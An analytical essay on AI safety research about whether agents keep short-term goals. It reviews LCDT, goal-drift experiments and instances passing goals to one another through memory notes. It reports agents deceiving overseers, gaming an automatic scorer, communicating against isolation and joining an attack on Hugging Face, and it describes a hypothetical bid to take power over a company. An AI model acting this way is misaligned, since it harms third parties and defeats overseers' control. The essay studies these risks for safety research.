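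*IID vs Myopia* argues that to keep a system myopic, a designer has to rule out decision theories that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, the instances making the system's separate decisions could bargain with each other, and might accept every change that benefits some of them and harms none. The system would then behave as though it had one consistent set of weights on all rewards, and would no longer be myopic in practice.

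Causal decision theory meets most of Xu and Hubinger's requirements, but they argue that a causal agent would modify itself to accept the deals, since agents that accept them do better on many problems. Suppose a customer will give the repair agent help worth 5 points at noon if the customer expects the agent to return 1 point in the evening. By evening the agent already has the help, so a causal agent would not return the point, and a customer who foresees this makes no offer. The agent can therefore gain 4 points by modifying itself at noon so that it will return the point. The noon change and the evening return fall within one episode, so a short horizon does not prevent the self-modification.

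The button gives the agent no such reason to rewrite itself. By the time Monday's agent can do so, its predecessor has already pressed the button or refrained, and rewriting can't change that. Self-modification would make the agent refrain only if it adopted a more general decision procedure than the customer's offer required, for instance by replacing causal decision theory entirely with functional decision theory.

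A commenter on the post also points out that forbidding uncertainty is not enough, because an agent could be certain that it is in a simulation. The agent would need a quite specific belief about its origins, and the commenter doubts that developers can shape beliefs so precisely. Xu and Hubinger mention work on agents that plan using only the most likely account of the world. Such an agent would ignore a 17 percent chance of being past step 1,000 and press the button, but it would refrain if the chance were 60 percent.

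### LCDT and its costs

In a more detailed proposal, Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT), the agent has a causal diagram in which some points are marked as agents' decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its current choice to another decision, including its own later ones. It then plans as though its choice had no influence on those decisions, while still counting its other effects on the world.

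An LCDT agent with an episode-bounded goal would press Xu and Hubinger's button, as an ordinary causal agent would. Unlike the causal agent, it would see no benefit in changing its decision theory, because it does not believe the change would affect its later decisions. It also always defects in the game where an agent can't tell training from deployment, because it assumes that nothing it does will influence the overseer and so considers only the 4 points for defecting in deployment. An overseer would therefore catch it in training.

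Another test asks the agent to imitate a human over several rounds, under a rule that rewards early mistakes. If the agent fails in every round but the last, the human copies the agent in the last round. Otherwise the human chooses between two actions at random in that round. Suppose there are ten rounds, with 1 point for a match in each of the first nine and 100 for a match in the last. Honest imitation earns 9 + 50 = 59 points on average, and deliberately failing the first nine rounds earns 100. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore fail on purpose, but an LCDT agent ignores its influence on the human and imitates honestly throughout.

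LCDT also makes an agent useless for many ordinary jobs. The agent wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it does not believe that asking would make a difference. If a human's approval determines its reward, it is indifferent between all its actions. The post therefore suggests using LCDT agents mainly to simulate people or other systems, where the score depends on matching their output rather than influencing them. Weaker versions do not seem to help, because an agent that considers its influence through just one other decision already behaves deceptively in the imitation game.

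LCDT also depends on which parts of the world the agent marks as agents. If it models a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of them marked as an agent, LCDT does not stop it from deceiving that person. The agent may also sometimes do harm without directly influencing any decision. In one commenter's example, a person is about to choose between two buttons. The agent could swap what the buttons do, and would not regard this as affecting the person's choice. The reply was that the agent would at least see no reason to hide the swap.

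The same commenter argues that the agent's picture of the world becomes incoherent. An agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite has to assume that burning it would not change what the owner will decide to do, so it could be 99 percent sure that the kite was gone and 80 percent sure that the owner was still flying it. Hubinger accepts this incoherence, arguing that it appears only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect how it learns. But it may lead to very bad decisions. For example, the agent might delete itself to free up disk space because it assumes that its later self will act the same way regardless.

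Hubinger answers that LCDT is meant to prevent deception, not to make an agent good. If the agent would delete itself, it will do so in training, where its developers can correct it. The commenter replies that an LCDT agent would accept almost any harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, so developers might struggle to find one that behaved well even in training. This seems a serious problem for agents that act in the world, but less so for those that only simulate.

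LCDT does not solve the problem of uncertain position either. Suppose somebody runs 1,000 simulations of an agent and rewards each simulated copy for taking a certain action. If the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, it may put the chance that it is simulated at 1,000 in 1,001. A reward of slightly more than 0.001 points in each simulation would then be enough to make it take the action, even if the real agent would lose 1 point by doing so. A simple program can check the action and give the reward, and since that program is not an agent, LCDT does not cut the link between the action and the reward.

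LCDT also does not limit an agent's goal in time. The post acknowledges that an LCDT agent could start building a factory because it expected its later self to continue the work, as long as the plan did not depend on influencing anyone. An agent with an episode-bounded goal would have no interest in a factory that opened after the episode, but developers would have to supply that goal separately.

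### Would training remove the cooperation?

Developers may not need a special decision theory if ordinary training already teaches agents to refuse to cooperate. According to a comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*, policy-gradient training rewards defection in prisoner's dilemmas, counterfactual muggings, and cases like the customer's offer at noon. As with the sloppy patch, agents that press the button by chance score 1 point more on average, so each update makes pressing more likely, regardless of what the agents believed about their predecessors.

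The pressure is weak if the agent almost never presses. It is about 25 times weaker when the chance of pressing is 1 percent than when it is 50 percent. An agent that never pressed would never learn that pressing increases its reward. Other methods can behave differently, as Q-learning did when it settled into cooperation by accident.

This also requires training to include situations like the button. The commenter expects reward-seekers not to collude if developers train them in sufficiently similar environments with several agents. Training on isolated episodes would not weaken the superrational argument, just as it would not weaken a wider goal. The commenter is less confident about agents that think they may be in a simulation, because whoever ran the simulation could reward the same actions that training rewards, so training would do little or nothing to discourage the idea. Another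 comment says it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce myopic reasoning by rewarding behavior alone, and recommends looking for ways to check the reasoning itself.

In all these cases, an agent behaves as if it cared about more of the future, but its goal stays the same. An agent that refrains because of its predecessor gives no weight to its successor's 10 points, and one that maintains the shared tools does so for the sake of its own third day. Researchers could test whether an agent cares only about its own episode by credibly telling it that its predecessor was an unrelated program that pressed the button at random. An agent that cared only about its own episode would then have no reason to refrain and should press. One that cared about the next episode should still refrain, because its successor would still lose 10 points if it pressed.

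## Do episode-bounded goals last once a model is in use?

The updates that discouraged an agent from looking past its episode stop when training ends. If the repair agent begins to care about tomorrow's job after deployment, the point it loses will not lead to an update that pushes it back toward sloppy patches.

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so every new instance starts with whatever goal training produced. Instances can then differ only because of what they read, including their instructions, the conversation so far, notes from earlier instances and the software they work on. If one instance's goal changes, the change ends with that instance unless something carries it to another.

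Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* discusses goals that spread from one instance to another. One commenter on the essay points out that work done in use isn't deleted as soon as it is finished, and that later instances can affect the same project. A goal that extends beyond the episode may therefore affect behavior for the first time in use, even if it had no effect in isolated training episodes. The estimate of a 55 percent chance that a near-future reward-seeker wants reward only on its current episode would not cover goals that change later through contact between instances.

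### How could an instance acquire a long-term goal?

Redwood Research argues that episode-bounded goals may not survive contact between instances of a model. At some point one instance takes up an ambitious long-term goal, which gives it a reason to pass that goal on to others. Instances that care only about their current task have no similar reason to pass on theirs, so the long-term goal becomes more common over a long deployment.

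The first instance might take up the goal by chance, say on one task in a million. Developers who test the model on 10,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing this happen, but a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce about one such instance daily. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from May 2026, adds that the goal may arise only in conditions that tests do not reproduce, such as real work with access to far more computing power. A model could therefore pass its tests without deceiving anyone and still become dangerous later.

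An ambitious task might also lead an instance to a long-term goal. An agent that has to advance a whole field of research has permission to change a lot around it, and current models seem especially likely to misbehave on tasks they cannot complete honestly. If the agent hides a failure, it may then have to hide the cover-up, and each time it has more to lose from being discovered. But these pressures don't by themselves extend the goal past the episode, because if the repair agent wants only its score, it has no reason to keep up the cover-up once that score is final.

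The third possibility applies to models that learned to want reward, because there may be no reward once they are in use. Such a model might see that its own work has transformed its surroundings, and know that its developers do not train on work done in deployment. It could then act on the small chance that it is in training after all, pursue the other things it wants, or start to think about what it should want. Redwood Research expects a capable agent to notice that much of what happens next depends on what it decides it should want, and considers the outcome of this reflection highly unpredictable.

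The effect of the missing reward depends on what else the agent wants. Let q be the repair agent's estimate of the probability that someone will score today's job. A sloppy patch is then worth q points on average. If the agent wants only reward, it will leave a sloppy patch even at q = 0.001, because a clean one earns it nothing. But suppose it also has a slight preference for software that keeps working, worth 0.02 points. In training, with q close to 1, this preference never changed the agent's behavior, so training did not select against it. Once q falls below 0.02, the agent patches cleanly.

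A weak preference can therefore determine the agent's behavior when reward becomes unlikely. This argument doesn't show that the preference is long-term, since the agent could equally have a slight liking for tidy files. Redwood Research's case for long-term goals depends more on what happens next.

### Would the goal spread?

An instance with a goal years in the future benefits from every other instance that works toward the same goal. It can influence other instances' goals by writing to a shared memory file, sending messages or leaving comments in code that they will read. An instance whose goal covers only its current task gains nothing by influencing later instances' goals or by protecting them from such influence.

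Redwood Research gives the example of a model that dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats AI systems. Usually an instance does something small about it, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant text. Occasionally, one writes a note in the model's long-term memory that makes later instances care more about the issue. Their concern might eventually grow strong enough to motivate them to take power over the company. Testing before release would probably not reveal this, because the testers would need a memory that had built up over an equally long period.

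The episode-bounded goal has an advantage too, because every new instance starts with it, without needing a note. The long-term goal has to be passed on to new instances each time. Suppose a repair agent that has taken up such a goal runs for one day and leaves a note that converts an average of R other agents the next day, and each of them does the same. If R is 0.5, one accidental convert leads to an average total of two converts, including itself, before the goal dies out. If R is 1.5, an average of about 58 agents hold the goal on the tenth day after the first conversion, and nearly 1,000 hold it on the seventeenth.

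R depends on how many instances read each note and what they do after reading it, so we can't tell which of these cases is realistic just from knowing that only one side has a motive to write notes.

### Why would another instance adopt it?

An instance that wants reward could report the note instead. Redwood Research itself says that one reward-seeking instance would readily report another if this earned it reward. If each agent that reads the note adopts its goal with probability a and reports the note with probability b, and the company deletes the note after the first report, then on average at most a/b agents adopt the goal, however many might have read the note. If a is 2 percent and b is 10 percent, that is at most 0.2 agents per note, far too few for the goal to spread.

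But a reward-seeker reports things to get reward, and there may be no reward once the model is in use. Unless the company rewards reports, such an agent has no more reason to report the note than to ignore it.

The instance that wrote the note may also offer a reward for helping. Redwood Research suggests that an ambitious instance could promise others reward if they help it take control. Reward takes almost no resources to give, so the promise would be believable if the plan seemed likely to work. Suppose reporting the note earns the repair agent 1 point today, while helping earns it 100 points next month if the plan succeeds. If the agent values reward for its present actions equally whether it comes now or later, it will help if it thinks the plan has more than a 1 percent chance of success. If it cares only about reward that arrives today, it will report the note.

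An agent that helps an ambitious instance in exchange for something it wants has not changed its goal, and it would switch sides for a better offer. The ambitious instance would gain a helper that may not recruit others. This could still be dangerous, but it would not show that episode-bounded goals are unstable.

The reader might also adopt the goal without weighing any advantage. Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they are given, so an instance that finds misconduct in shared code may continue it even if nobody tried to persuade it. Redwood Research notes that misconduct could become more common this way without any instance planning it. This route requires the least of current models, and researchers have begun to test it.

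### What could keep the goal short?

Developers may continue to train a model while it is in use. If the model's episodes affect each other, as when several agents work on the same software, this training may renew its episode-bounded goal.

Other kinds of online training could have the opposite effect. A company might train the model to reproduce its recent conversations and code so that it remembers them. What one instance wrote could then enter the parameters that every later instance starts from, and clearing the memory files would no longer remove it. By contrast, Redwood Research points out that an instance has no obvious way to pass a message to its successors when training reinforces the answers people rate highly.

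Without online training, a company can stop the spread by running instances that keep no memory, or limit it by clearing the memory from time to time. If R is 1.5 and the company erases all notes every five days, a single convert leads to about eight on the fifth day, and then the spread has to start again. But memory is useful, so developers have a reason to keep it. Shared code is also a form of memory, and a company can't erase it without losing the work.

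A firm character might help even if memory lasts. Redwood Research proposes training models to hold rules against developing a desire for power, and to handle any desire for reward in a stable and predictable way. An instance with this character might read the note and decline to act on it. But if that character leads the model to see all its instances as one individual, the model's values could stay steady while it comes to care about the results of more instances.

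### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. No stock served both goals. The models then received news stories and emails from staff and clients that favored the other goal but contained no orders to switch. The researchers compared the share of the budget invested in stocks that served the assigned goal with and without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a drift score of 0.2.

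The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a brief instruction to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimize emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

In another test, Arike and colleagues told each model to pursue a temporary goal until the fund reached a set target, such as a total value of 5 billion dollars, and then to switch to its main goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models tended to continue with the temporary goal afterwards, either by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell those they already held. The researchers found signs that models increasingly repeat earlier patterns as the text they are processing grows longer. If that explains the result, a temporary goal can outlast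 its limit through repetition alone, since the models gained nothing by extending it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then let GPT-4o-mini, an older model that did drift, run the fund for 30 steps, and gave its full record to the newer models to continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the older model's drift and generally moved even further from the assigned goal. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed their instructions.

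The temporary goal caused more trouble. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal in full within ten steps. Most of the others recognized which goal now applied and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the entire budget. Another possible explanation is that these models knew their goal but failed to undo GPT-4o-mini's investments.

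In a further test, each model continued from its own record of 15 steps spent maximizing profits, but the researchers had rewritten the original instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept maximizing profits had missed the change or had detected it and continued anyway.

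Following the original instructions did not reliably protect models from drift either. Qwen3-235B followed them more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when a user's message contradicted them, but it was notably prone to drift in several settings. A second simulation, in which models ranked emergency room patients, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the environment.

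These experiments make it more plausible that one instance will adopt another's behavior without being given an argument or a reward. But the researchers assigned all the goals in the instructions, and none of the models had to choose between its own score and a later one. The experiments also stopped at the first handover, while a goal would have to survive many handovers to spread.

Cath (2026), in *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, describes tests under way with the UK AI Security Institute. A model receives the record of an agent that has already misbehaved, and can continue the misconduct, correct it or ignore it. Preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue it, but Cath gives no rates. Cath notes that a model that continues the misconduct may only be playing a role, and that models are getting better at recognizing records prepared for them.

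Cath leaves open how many handovers misconduct can survive when each instance sees only a summary of the previous one's work. Researchers could ask the same about time horizons. They could start with a record in which an agent gives up points on its own task to help with later tasks, and let each new instance write the notes for the next. If the fifth instance still gave up points this way, and instances that started from a neutral record did not, the longer horizon would have spread.

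### What has happened in practice?

The clearest public case of a trait spreading between instances involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. For a while, it often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, where its instances could read what others had posted. Redwood Research treats this as an accidental trait that spread during use. Cath attributes it to the large amount of toxic material on X, which could have affected many instances separately. In either case, the instances picked up a persona rather than a long-term goal.

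Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, reported that an early version had written notes to future instances of itself. An agent that wants only its present score normally gains nothing from such notes. But if a test had instructed the model to pursue a lasting aim, the model could have written them to follow that instruction, without having a long-term goal of its own. The notes are evidence that a model may try to influence its successors, but they don't show whether the successors would go along with it.

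A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of that research organization and one from Redwood Research, describes the case. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

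The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their common aim was therefore a passing score on the current test, and much of what an agent did for the others could also help it pass.

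| What agents did | Possible benefit to their own score |
|---|---|
| Asked for help and shared methods | Direct |
| Traded favors | Direct, if the other agent kept its side |
| Gave their findings to a newer agent with the same task | Some, while both were running |
| Risked failing their own task to test an idea for the group | Usually little |
| Arranged for others to learn about the scorer after they had finished | None |

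The agents that risked their own tasks often had little to lose. Other agents looked for volunteers who had almost used up their budgets, or who believed the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen the answer. If an agent expects to fail anyway, even a weak inclination to cooperate could be enough to make it help.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Passing on information about the scorer could make an agent fail its own task and, by METR's account, offered it no personal benefit. One agent called this altruistic in its reasoning. An agent that accepts such a risk appears to give some weight to other episodes, unless it reasons that agents like itself will all make the same choice. The agents might also have been following a habit. A researcher told METR that they had learned to collaborate in some of their training, and they may have taken requests from other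 agents as instructions.

Even on the first reading, the agents cared about other instances, but METR's account does not suggest that they cared about a more distant future. They helped other agents on the same test, over the same few days. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* likewise sees the agents as working backward from a "not especially interesting goal", to pass the task.

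The agents also did not need a new final goal to join the attack. What they spread to one another was mostly a plan. METR found that of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

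The agents also kept pursuing a score even though they were partly wrong about how they would be scored. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work to see how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI had not included that check. So in this case, the belief that someone would score them was enough to keep agents working for the score outside training, without stopping to reconsider what they wanted.

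The incident also shows how hard it is to tell whether agents copied a behavior from one another or developed it independently. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had used to leave messages, erasing their messages. By July 8, new agents had found the same opening and started leaving messages again, so the model's tendency to write them had survived the erasure. Similarly, METR believes two agents invented personal mailboxes separately, about five hours apart, before a third explicitly copied the idea. Anyone who finds the same goal in many instances would need equally detailed records to know whether it had spread or arisen separately.

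METR could not run new tests on the main model involved, and its investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, so it may have missed agents with longer-term aims.

Two months before the incident, Redwood Research had judged it quite unlikely that current models would become consistently hostile through spread, because they were unreliable, bad at hiding what they did and bad at long-term planning. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for several days, so unreliability may be less of an obstacle than Redwood assumed. Concealment still seems to be an obstacle. On July 4, the earlier agents' traffic overloaded the system they were using, and the outage led to a security investigation the next day.
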